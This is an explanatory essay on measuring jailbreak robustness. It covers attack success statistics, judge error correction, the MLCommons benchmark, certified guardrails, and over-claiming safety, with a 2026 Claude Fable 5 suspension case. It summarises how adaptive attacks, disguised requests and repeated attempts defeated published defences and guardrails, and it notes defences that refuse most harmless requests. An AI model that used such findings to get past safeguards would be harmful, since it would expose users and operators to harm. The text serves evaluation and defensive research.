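If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. A model that refuses 99.5% of the time would therefore probably comply at least once if someone ran an automated script against it for an afternoon.

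Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to the smallest version of Llama 2, without any attack and at a common default temperature (the setting for how random the choice of words is). With one attempt per request, none of their three judges counted any successes. With 100 attempts per request, a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions counted a success for 50% of the requests. A manual reading, which the researchers call informal, gave about 42%.

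These figures can't be put back into the formula to find the chance of an answer per attempt, because that chance probably differs between requests. Perhaps half of them have a fair chance of getting an answer and the other half almost none, in which case further attempts would add little. A team that expects persistent attackers should report the success rate after different numbers of attempts, for example 1, 10 and 100, and give the plain requests as many attempts as the attack prompts. Otherwise, successes that repetition alone would have produced may be attributed to the attack.

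The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless responses about 63% of the time. If a single flag is enough to count a request as broken, the measured attack success rate can be high even for a model that never gave a harmful answer, so somebody needs to check the flagged responses.

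Kapoor and colleagues estimated the chance that a model would give a harmful response instead of a refusal. Their method can give some warning if the model reveals the probabilities of its next words. They compared their estimates with 100 responses to each of 540 combinations of request and attack template. The rankings from the estimates and the actual responses agreed moderately well, with correlations from 0.53 to 0.73 on the four models. The method can't replace repeated attempts, but it can help a team decide where to concentrate them.

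### Many attacks on few seeds

The calculations so far assume independent trials, which jailbreak tests seldom have. If a team applies 11 attacks to 24 seed prompts, it gets 264 trials, but the 11 responses to one seed tend to resemble one another because some requests are easier to get answered. Kapoor and colleagues found in their own data that attack success varied by both request and template, so they used a regression that accounted for both.

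The standard correction uses the within-seed correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two responses to the same seed are no more alike than responses to different seeds, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. With m trials per seed:

effective sample = number of trials ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For a correlation of 0.3, which is only an illustration:

264 ÷ (1 + 10 × 0.3) = 264 ÷ 4 = 66

The 264 trials carry about as much information as 66 independent ones, which doubles the margin of error. For a success rate near 19%, it is about 9 percentage points instead of 5.

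Adding attacks does little to make the measured rate more precise. With 100 attacks on the same 24 seeds, the team would have 2,400 trials but an effective sample of 78, and no number of attacks could raise that sample above 80. Doubling the seeds to 48 and keeping the 11 attacks gives an effective sample of 132. Extra attacks are still useful for finding weaknesses, but a team that wants a more precise rate should write more seeds.

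The correction for seeds is enough if the claim is only about these 11 attacks. For a claim about jailbreaks in general, the attacks are also a sample. There are only 11 of them, and the team probably did not choose them at random.

In the invented test of Model A, each seed produced six responses. With the same correlation, the 300 responses are equivalent to 300 ÷ 2.5 = 120 independent ones. A 5% failure rate then corresponds to 6 failures in 120, which gives an interval from about 2% to 11%. This interval does not account for errors by the judge.

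### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge can miss harmful responses and flag harmless ones. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes. The observed rate mixes correct flags with false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

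true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The judge of Model A flagged 5% of the responses. If its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity 0.97:

(0.05 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 0.023

The estimate is 2.3%, less than half the observed rate. In 1,000 responses, about 23 would be harmful, and the judge would flag 21 of them. It would also flag 29 of the 977 harmless ones. Although the judge is right on 97% of harmless responses, it produces more false alarms than correct flags because harmless responses are much more common.

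Applying the same correction to both ends of the interval from 2% to 11% gives 0 to about 9%. The lower end becomes 0 because false alarms alone could account for a rate of 2%.

That interval is still too narrow, because it treats the judge's error rates as known. If the false-alarm rate were 5% instead of 3%, the estimate would be zero, and at 1% it would be 4.5%. A team that found three false alarms among 100 harmless responses could not rule out either rate, since the 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. When the attack success rate is low, labelling more harmless responses may therefore improve the estimate more than running more attacks.

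The correction also works only if the judge makes errors at the same rate on the test responses as on the sample that people labelled. There is good reason to doubt this, because in tests by Zhou and colleagues, changing only the framing reversed up to 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts. Random variation can't explain this, since GPT-4o-mini's verdicts disagreed on only 0.5% of replies when it scored the same unaltered replies three times. Taking the majority of three verdicts hardly helped, as 18.2% still changed.

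Results for most judges barely changed, and the weakness depended on the instructions as well as the model. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini stricter instructions to grade only the harmful content, the figure fell from 19.9% to 1.7%. A team therefore has to validate the exact combination of model and instructions it uses. Because different attacks produce different styles of response, the labelled sample should include responses to every attack in the test.

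Replacing the judge can move an attack from first to last in a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models and scored each attack in three ways. One family of attacks had a success rate of 96.0% when software searched for refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to the language model with the StrongREJECT instructions. That family ranked first on the first two measures and last on the third.

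The researchers read one model's 50 final responses and found that 31 only reworded the request. That supports the low figure for this attack, but the language-model judge was more lenient than the classifier on another attack, giving it a success rate of 37.3% rather than zero. Without independent labels, nobody knows which was right, and Nguyen and colleagues don't claim to know. They also ran the experiment only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

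### Settings that change the result

The number of attempts allowed can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. In the same study, one attack beat another by 32 percentage points when it had up to 25 attempts and the other had one. When the researchers allowed each up to five, the first attack trailed by 50 points. They also reduced the number of separate searches the first attack could run, so the change in attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

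Details that papers often omit can also change the measured success rate. Beyer and colleagues set up one attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six ways, each of which a competent researcher might have chosen. They varied details such as the model's numerical precision and the template that marks where the user's message begins. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85% with a system message and was 47% without one.

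Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, looked at system prompts more closely. They used three kinds of attack to generate prompts against seven open-weight models with no special instructions, then sent the same prompts to the same models under five system prompts that gave the model a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted. None of the system prompts mentioned safety. The success rate of one attack rose from 2% to 58% on one model, while that of a different attack fell from 54% to as little as 2% on another.

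In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality produced a higher success rate than the default. This is about what chance would produce. If the six conditions differed only at random, the default would have the highest success rate about one time in six, so some personality would beat it in 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations. The size of the changes is far better evidence than their number, since chance could hardly explain a rise from 2% to 58%.

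No personality was consistently safer or more dangerous, so a team can't correct for the effect by adding a few points. The effect also appeared with ordinary role prompts that users had shared, which lowered a 14% success rate by up to 10 points or raised it by up to 50. The models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, and current commercial models may be steadier. Still, a test without a system prompt gives little assurance about a product that has one. Park and colleagues recommend testing under several conditions. A team with money for only one should use the system prompt that the product's customers will get.

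### The MLCommons results

These problems combine in the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, a large and careful test. Maple and colleagues gave each of the eight systems 24 seed prompts per hazard, first as plain requests and then under 11 attacks. They prepared a twelfth but left it out of the results because the judge could not assess it properly. Each prompt was a single text message, and the attacker could not see inside the model.

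The judge gave each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for treating the harm as acceptable and one for helping somebody to commit it. For most hazards, a response counted as unsafe if it scored 2 on either. An unsafe response may therefore be of no use to an attacker, so these figures can't be compared with figures from a judge that scores only useful help.

| Responses judged unsafe | Plain requests | Under attack | Resilience Gap |
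|---|---|---|---|
| All hazards | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 points |
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 points |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 points |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 points |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 points |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |

The gap varies mainly because the starting points do. Under attack, all 11 hazards ended up within eight points of one another, so the hazards that the systems had refused most reliably at the start worsened the most. The 1.56% figure for violent crimes is based on only three flagged responses out of 192, and because the judge is imperfect, it may be that none of the three was unsafe.

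Hardly any of the systems had a gap close to the average of 7.57 points. The three smaller ones had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero. Three of those five, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, so the judge flagged fewer of their responses with an attack than without one.

Several explanations fit the results for those three models, so Maple and colleagues don't call them immune to jailbreaks. The models may have recognised the attacks and refused. They may have failed to understand the disguised requests, in which case a more capable model could do worse. Or they may have given harmful answers in a form that the judge could not read. A useful check would be to disguise harmless requests in the same way. A model that refuses those as well is reacting to the disguise, which may protect it against known attacks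 but not new ones. MLCommons says it may test for this in future.

The change from the 19.8-point gap reported in the previous release also doesn't show that models have improved. Maple and colleagues point out that the systems, seeds, attacks and judge have all changed.

The judge is the weakest part of the benchmark. On responses that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones, which gives a sensitivity of 0.836 and a specificity of 0.621. Putting these into the correction for the rate under attack gives

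(0.1865 + 0.621 − 1) ÷ (0.836 + 0.621 − 1) ≈ −0.42

A rate of minus 42% is impossible. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses would flag about that share of a perfectly safe model's output, yet this one flagged only 18.65% of the responses under attack. The error rates therefore can't hold for the benchmark's responses as a whole. The labelled set may have contained more borderline responses, while the benchmark probably produced many plain, easily recognised refusals. Nobody outside MLCommons can correct the published rates, and Maple and colleagues warn against treating them as precise.

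The labels also have limits. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and agreed well on whether they were unsafe (0.88 on the researchers' measure of agreement), but each of the other 819 had only one labeller. The labelled set also omits two of the benchmark's attacks.

To reduce the effect of the judge's errors, MLCommons grades each system by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a fixed reference system. If the judge overstates every rate by the same proportion, the error cancels out. It doesn't cancel if the judge is more likely to mark one system's responses unsafe because of their style, a possibility that Maple and colleagues acknowledge. The grades also depend on how safe the reference is, because a system no safer than the reference still gets a "Good".

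Only the top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute threshold, an unsafe rate of at most 0.1%. The test of plain requests is too small to show that a system meets it. A system that answered all 264 requests safely would get the grade, but the upper bound on its true unsafe rate would be about 1.1%, eleven times the threshold.

MLCommons withheld its results for each system on each hazard, which would have had wide margins of error. With only 24 plain requests for each hazard, a system that gave no unsafe responses could still have a true unsafe-response rate of almost 12%. This sampling uncertainty is easy to calculate, but a published margin would have left out the judge's errors, because the judge returns only "violating" or "non-violating", with no measure of confidence. Readers would have taken the margin for the whole uncertainty, so MLCommons was right not to publish it.

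Maple and colleagues also disclosed a fault that no reader could have found. One of the tested systems, Qwen 2.5 7B, had helped generate the prompts for one attack and choose the settings for others, although the rules were meant to exclude such models. Its gap may therefore be too large. The researchers found the overlap only after the test, kept the system in, and calculated that removing the affected attack would not change its grade.

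This benchmark is good evidence that known attacks weaken some of the eight open-weight systems tested, especially the smaller ones, but it doesn't give a reliable rate of unsafe responses for any of them. In single-message tests, an automated judge flagged 11.08% of the systems' responses to plain harmful requests and 18.65% under 11 known attacks, and its error rate on those responses is unknown. The seed requests were also not a random sample, since MLCommons had chosen ones that most systems answered safely but at least two did not.

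### A certificate for a guardrail

A team can also set a limit before the test and accept only a system whose upper bound stays below it. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) does this for a guardrail, a filter that blocks or allows text going into or out of another model. The guardrail is an ordinary language model with a system prompt that specifies what to block. The user chooses the largest acceptable share of missed attacks, α, and the acceptable chance that the certificate is wrong, δ.

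The simpler of their two methods works as follows:

1. Generate 20 candidate system prompts from a set of training examples.
2. Run each candidate on separate labelled examples and count the attacks it misses.
3. Calculate a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on each candidate's rate of missed attacks.
4. Discard every candidate whose bound is above α.
5. Choose the remaining candidate that lets through the most harmless text.

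The bounds have to be stricter than for a single test, because one of 20 candidates may look good by luck. The researchers therefore divide δ by 20. With δ at 10%, the allowed chance of error is 0.5% per candidate. Certifying a miss rate of at most 10% then takes at least 51 malicious examples, even for a candidate that misses none of them. With only one candidate, 22 would be enough. The same correction applies when a team tries 20 versions of a defence and reports the best one, though such teams seldom mention the other 19.

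The first method returns nothing if no candidate passes. This happened in four of the 12 experiments on prompt injection, an attack in which somebody puts instructions to the model in its input. The second method uses the results to write better candidates during the search. Without restrictions, the candidates would start to fit the certification examples, which would invalidate the guarantee, so the method strictly limits how much information from those examples the search can use. It found a certified prompt in all 12 experiments.

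Every certified guardrail stayed within its limit on a separate held-out set of examples. Stricter limits blocked more harmless text. On one dataset, with GPT-4o-mini as the guardrail, the second method let through 86% of harmless text at a limit of 30%, but only 58% at a limit of 10%.

The certificate guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure will choose a guardrail that misses at most a share α of attacks drawn from the same source as the certification examples. This guarantee is proven, as few other claims about jailbreak defences are. It assumes nothing about what those attacks look like and holds for samples of any size, though with a small sample the procedure may be unable to certify any guardrail.

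The guarantee is still modest. With a limit of 10%, the guardrail may let through one attack in ten. Someone who sends 10 attacks drawn at random from the same source would then get at least one past it about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10).

An attacker has no reason to draw at random, and Jawad and colleagues exclude adaptive attackers from the guarantee. The guarantee also lapses if the mix of attacks or users changes, or if somebody replaces the model behind the guardrail. Since providers update hosted models and attackers try new methods, it may not stay valid for long. It covers only the guardrail's decision to block or allow, so it can't show whether the model would have given a harmful answer.

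The researchers tested one stronger attacker, who could try up to 100 variations of each attack. The guardrail with the 10% limit missed at most 7% of the attacks, while two guardrails that other methods had optimised without a limit missed up to about 80%. This is encouraging, but it is an ordinary test result for one kind of attack on one dataset, so the researchers are right to keep it separate from the certificate.

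The certificate is most useful to a company whose incoming text changes slowly. It can keep labelling random samples of that text and comparing the rate of missed attacks with the limit. If the rate rises clearly above the limit, the incoming text or the model has probably changed, and the company needs a new certificate.

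## Why an over-claimed result is a hazard

An over-claim is a statement of safety or danger that is stronger or broader than its evidence supports. It may look like a fault of style, but it can do harm even if every prompt in the corpus stays locked away. The argument has three premises:

1. People act on claims about safety.
2. Someone who believes an exaggerated claim is likely to remove other safeguards, or never to add them.
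3. Attackers don't have to keep to the attacks that the testers tried.

If all three are true, an over-claim raises the expected harm, whether or not anyone meant to mislead.

Suppose a bank's chatbot receives 1,000 attack prompts a year. The maker of the bank's filter claims the filter stops 99% of attacks, but it stops only 70% of the ones the bank gets. The bank also pays reviewers, who catch 80% of what the filter misses.

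| Attacks that get through in a year | If the filter stopped 99% | With the real figure of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reviewers | 2 | 60 |
| Filter alone | 10 | 300 |

If the maker's figure were right, dismissing the reviewers would let through eight more attacks a year, which the bank might accept to save their salaries. The actual increase is 240. The filter is still useful, and all the extra harm comes from a staffing decision that the maker's figure seemed to justify.

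### Whether people act on the claims

Nobody seems to have measured well how often buyers drop a safeguard after reading a favourable test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) warns that people risk deploying defences that only appear robust, but it did not study deployment. The evidence for the first two premises therefore comes from individual cases. In the clearest one, Anthropic relied on an unverified claim of isolation when it ran its cyber evaluations without the usual classifiers.

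Experts probably discount over-claimed results already, but the person who decides whether to keep the reviewers is seldom an expert on jailbreaks. Experts also can't know how much to discount a given claim, because the gap between reported and measured attack success rates varies from one defence to another. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, measured rates of up to 53.4% against a defence whose developers had reported 0% in some settings. Nasr and colleagues measured 96% against another defence with a reported rate of 2%.

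Published papers often lack the details readers need to judge their results. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review that found only 16% of 445 articles on benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If readers respond by distrusting every team equally, a team that has measured carefully gets no more credit than one that hasn't.

The third premise is nearly true by definition. The exception is the many lazy attackers who will try only what they find on a forum, since a test of known attacks gives some evidence of how well a system will resist them. An exaggerated claim might even discourage a few. But anyone can check whether a public chatbot resists an attack by trying it, so the exaggeration is unlikely to work for long.

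### Known attacks taken for all attacks

The most common over-claim is probably describing a defence as robust to attacks in general after testing it only against a fixed set of known attacks.

Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12. In the retest, most of the 12 had rates above 90%.

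| Type of defence | Number retested | Attack success rate on retesting |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Extra training against attacks | 3 | 96–100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| Hidden checks that the attacker should not know about | 2 | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

These rates assume a determined attacker with a lot of computing power, so they don't mean that 95% of an ordinary person's first attempts would work. One hidden check had an attack success rate of 76% against an attacker who did not know how it worked, and 95% against one who did. The tests also differed between defences, and Nasr and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the defences.

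Calling the 12 defences useless would be another over-claim, because Nasr and colleagues say that filters are easy to add and can stop unsophisticated attacks. They reject the claim of robustness, and they advise people who propose a defence to spend some time trying to break it themselves, since they are often best placed to find its weaknesses. A team that hasn't done this can still publish its result, as long as it says "against these known attacks" in the same sentence as the number.

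### No failures taken for safety

A correctly scoped claim can still be wrong if it presents the absence of failures as proof of safety. After no failures in 100 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is still almost 3%, and that bound is valid only if the tester was competent.

In one comparison by Nasr and colleagues, a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none of the scenarios, while participants in a public contest succeeded in all of them. On a selected subset, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time. Someone who had seen only the fixed-attack result could have truthfully reported that testing found no failures.

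Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can't prove a defence robust and can only fail to break it. How far that failure is evidence of robustness depends on how hard the testers tried. A reader can conclude very little from "We found no jailbreak" without knowing the number of attempts, the time spent and what the testers knew about the defence.

### Credit given to the wrong component

When a guarded product refuses a request, either the guardrail blocked it or the model behind the guardrail refused it. Published results usually add the two together, and readers tend to credit the guardrail with the total.

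Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated them. This is a different study from *Unread or Unenforced?*, which probed the internal activity of content guards. When the guardrail blocks a prompt, the software returns a fixed message and never queries the model. Counting the fixed messages therefore gives the guardrail's refusals, and a judge can count the model's refusals among the remaining responses:

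guardrail's share = guardrail's blocks ÷ (guardrail's blocks + model's refusals)

A team can do this with responses it has already stored. The researchers applied it to one guardrail in front of two open-weight models, using the same 100 harmful requests in each setting:

| What the guardrail read | Its blocks | The model's refusals | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, because the request arrived in a kind of input it cannot read | 0 | All | 0% |
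| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An ordinary results table would describe all three settings in the same words.

In another of their tests, two guarded systems refused 100 and 91 of 100 requests, so they looked about equally safe. The first system's guardrail produced 99 of its refusals, but the second's produced none, and the model itself refused all 91 requests. A company that bought the second guardrail and later switched to a more compliant model would lose the protection it thought the guardrail provided. When the researchers tested such a model without a guardrail, attacks of this kind succeeded 60% of the time. A guardrail that could read both kinds of input cut the rate to 2%, while two that could read only one kind left it at 59% and 61%.

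Those two guardrails blocked no requests of that kind, harmful or harmless, because the content never reached them. The problem was missing input rather than poor detection, so a guardrail that covers that input would have helped, but training the existing two on more examples would not.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the share measures where the refusals came from, not how much harm the guardrail prevented. On one model, for example, the guardrail blocked 28 of 100 disguised requests, but the attack success rate fell by only nine percentage points, from 57% to 48%. Presumably the model would have refused most of the other blocked requests, or given answers too poor to count as harmful. A team that wants to measure what its guardrail adds therefore also has to run the same test without it.

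### A measurement artefact taken for a result

The guardrail's 99% share can't occur in real use, because the evaluator gave the guardrail the plain request from before the attacker disguised it. A defender who could read that request would already have defeated the disguise. The 1% attack success rate in that setting is an artefact of the test setup. When the guardrail read what the attacker had sent, the rate was 25–48%.

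The artefact can make a defence that does almost nothing look effective. A more elaborate defence called ECSO seemed to cut the attack success rate on one commercial model by 63 points. When Zhang and colleagues rescored it using only the text an attacker would send, the reduction was only three points, which could be due to chance.

Before testing, they registered a prediction that the plain request was helping ECSO recognise harm. The prediction was wrong, because giving the plain request to the step that judges harm made no measurable difference. The effect came mainly from a later step that rewrites the answer, because ECSO was then answering the plain request instead of the disguised one. The test had therefore scored ECSO on an easier input than the attack it was supposed to resist.

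The artefact inflated some defences' results more than others. On the two open-weight models, it made the guardrail look 24 to 47 points better and ECSO 12 to 36 points better. It made no significant difference to a third defence, which takes a vote among answers to paraphrased versions of the prompt. That defence reduced one attack's success rate from 57% to 2% however the researchers scored it, though it did much worse against another attack.

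Careful people could easily make this mistake because the standard code for the test has a single field for the prompt, so it can't record the difference between the original request and the text the attacker sends. The researchers also examined four other test programs and a widely used benchmark, and found places where the same error would be easy to make, but no other published number that it had inflated. They therefore limit their claim to a hazard with one confirmed case, rather than an error throughout the field.

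A defence can also look misleadingly successful if it refuses nearly everything. On Google's Gemini models, the set-up with the best safety figures in the study also refused 74–100% of comparable harmless requests. Its low attack success rate was real, but presenting it as an ability to recognise attacks would have been wrong.

### When the exaggeration is about danger

Overstated claims of danger are also a hazard, because people who act on them may withdraw something useful. Researchers have a motive to make such claims, since an attack that always works attracts more attention than one that works occasionally. One example is the 43% success rate that Souly and colleagues re-examined. In their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban did not treat a high attack success rate as stronger evidence if the number of attempts or the judge was unclear, which is a sensible rule for any reader.

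False alarms have one advantage over false reassurance, which is that people can usually restore whatever they withdrew. But defenders go without it until then, and after several false alarms people may ignore a real one.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government acted on a claim that somebody had jailbroken Claude Fable 5, a commercial model that Anthropic had released on 9 June. Fable 5 was a public version of Claude Mythos 5, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking.

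Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House that people could bypass the safeguards, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* adds that he was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Both accounts rely heavily on Politico's reporting. Officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model and reportedly gave it 90 minutes to do so.

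On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer.

The government never set out its technical case in public. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* cites David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who said that the government had received a warning about a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called it minor and refused to fix it. Officials reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. One unnamed source gave Semafor another reason, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. If that is true, the decision did not rest on the jailbreak alone.

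Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the concern. The company had seen a demonstration in which the model identified a few minor, known software flaws, which the company said other public models could find without any bypass. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* quotes the company's warning that withdrawing a model over such a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone.

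Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped to write the international standards for disclosing software flaws, read the research paper behind the dispute. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the model refused to review some code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. She considered this ordinary defensive work and thought nobody could block it without making the model worse at defence.

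Anthropic chose Moussouris and gave her the paper, so she was not a randomly selected referee. On the other hand, she sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order she was criticising. She appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. Dozens of others signed an open letter against the controls, and CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports their argument that several competing models could do the same things. The letter is good evidence about what those models can do, but it doesn't independently confirm the paper's contents.

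The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the government withdrew the controls on 30 June, four days after letting some trusted American organisations use Mythos again. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

Sacks and Anthropic disagree about how serious the problem was, and his claim that Amodei refused to fix it rests on his word. Nobody has publicly confirmed the Chinese access or said how much it mattered. Amazon would not say what it told the government. Officials also claimed that Amodei was at first unavailable because he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called this "absolutely false", but the dispute has no bearing on whether the model was dangerous.

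People disagree about whether there was a jailbreak at all. The commentator thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, says flatly that there wasn't, but still thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down. The answer depends on what the safeguards were for. If they were supposed to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws at all, the researchers got round them, but if they were supposed to stop it from helping attackers, Moussouris's description shows no such failure. Either way, the marginal uplift mattered more, and on the public evidence it was very small. The claim of danger was therefore probably an over-claim, unless the government had evidence it has not released.

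The dispute also weakens the reply that experts discount exaggerated claims. Many experts said within days that this one was exaggerated, but the officials had already acted. The programmer Willison (2026) agreed with Moussouris that the episode was absurd. In a remark that thezvi quotes, he added that non-technical decision-makers had spent months hearing that models able to craft cyberattacks were uniquely dangerous. Anthropic was one source of those warnings. Mythos Preview's performance in UK AISI's simulated attack gave them some basis, but they made it easier to mistake a minor finding for a serious one.

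When Fable 5 returned, Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier blocked the disputed technique "in over 99% of cases". This claim covers one technique, and anyone who repeats it as "Fable 5 is 99% secure" overstates its scope. The figure also doesn't measure how many legitimate requests the classifier blocks, so it doesn't refute Moussouris's earlier prediction that any fix would weaken the model for defenders. In July, she was still complaining about "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in defenders' way.

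### Understating what models can do

In his 2022 paper *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, the language-technology researcher Samuel Bowman argued that many of his colleagues, tired of inflated claims about language models, had begun to understate what the models could do. For example, researchers kept citing the failures of 2017 reading-comprehension systems after newer systems had largely overcome them. Bowman warned that such understatement makes researchers less credible and leaves everyone less prepared for more capable systems.

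In jailbreak research, understating a model's abilities usually means overstating its safety. Reassuring results about what a jailbroken model can do also go out of date quickly. In 2024 it was fair to say that many successful jailbreaks produced useless answers, because people had read and checked the answers. Repeating that about a current model that can carry out long tasks, without reading its answers, would be underclaiming.

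People can also underclaim about defences. In the guardrail study, the guardrail still reduced the attack success rate by 9 to 20 points when scored fairly, though this was much less than the 38 to 59 points measured with the flawed method. A company that concluded from the retest of 12 defences that nothing works, and removed the guardrail, would probably be worse off.

### What the law says about safety statements

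California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes some over-claims unlawful. It bars companies that train the largest AI models from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from those models, or about how they manage that risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also may not misstate how well they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

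The duty in SB 53 is narrow because a catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or the use of a biological weapon. An inflated claim about blocking fraud prompts falls outside it, as does nearly everything a university team or a small guardrail company publishes. Ordinary rules against deceptive advertising may still apply to the guardrail company. As worded, SB 53 is not limited to claims of safety, so a company could also break it by exaggerating a danger.

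The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this. No court seems to have ruled on the provision, so it is unclear how misleading a statement has to be to violate it. A company that records what it tested, and which judge scored the results, should find it easier to show that its statement was reasonable.

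### Caveats that exclude nothing

A team that worries about over-claiming may overcorrect by qualifying everything. "Results may not generalise to all settings" is true of every test, so readers learn nothing from it about the one being reported. But it sounds conscientious, and some readers will probably trust the headline number more because of it.

One way to check a caveat is to ask whether it could appear unchanged in a paper that reached the opposite conclusion. If it could, it gives no information about the result. "We did not test conversations longer than one message" passes, because a reader whose product supports long conversations can tell that the figure doesn't cover it. A caveat is more useful if it also gives the likely direction of the change, such as a higher success rate in longer conversations.

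Anthropic's statement on Fable 5 includes two caveats about jailbreaks. The company suspected that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to them. This is surely right, but it would be true whether jailbreaks happened once a year or once an hour. The company also said that no tester had found a "universal jailbreak", meaning a method that very broadly bypasses the safeguards and unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. A single method that unlocked most kinds of hacking would disprove this claim. But "very broadly" and "a wide range" have no stated threshold, so the company and its critics can disagree about whether a particular jailbreak counts. Setting the threshold before the test, say at half of a named list of tasks, would prevent most of that disagreement.

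The position of a caveat matters as well as its wording. If the tests covered only English and half the bank's customers write in Spanish, that limitation belongs beside the attack success rate. The person deciding whether to keep the reviewers is unlikely to find it in an appendix, below nine generic limitations.
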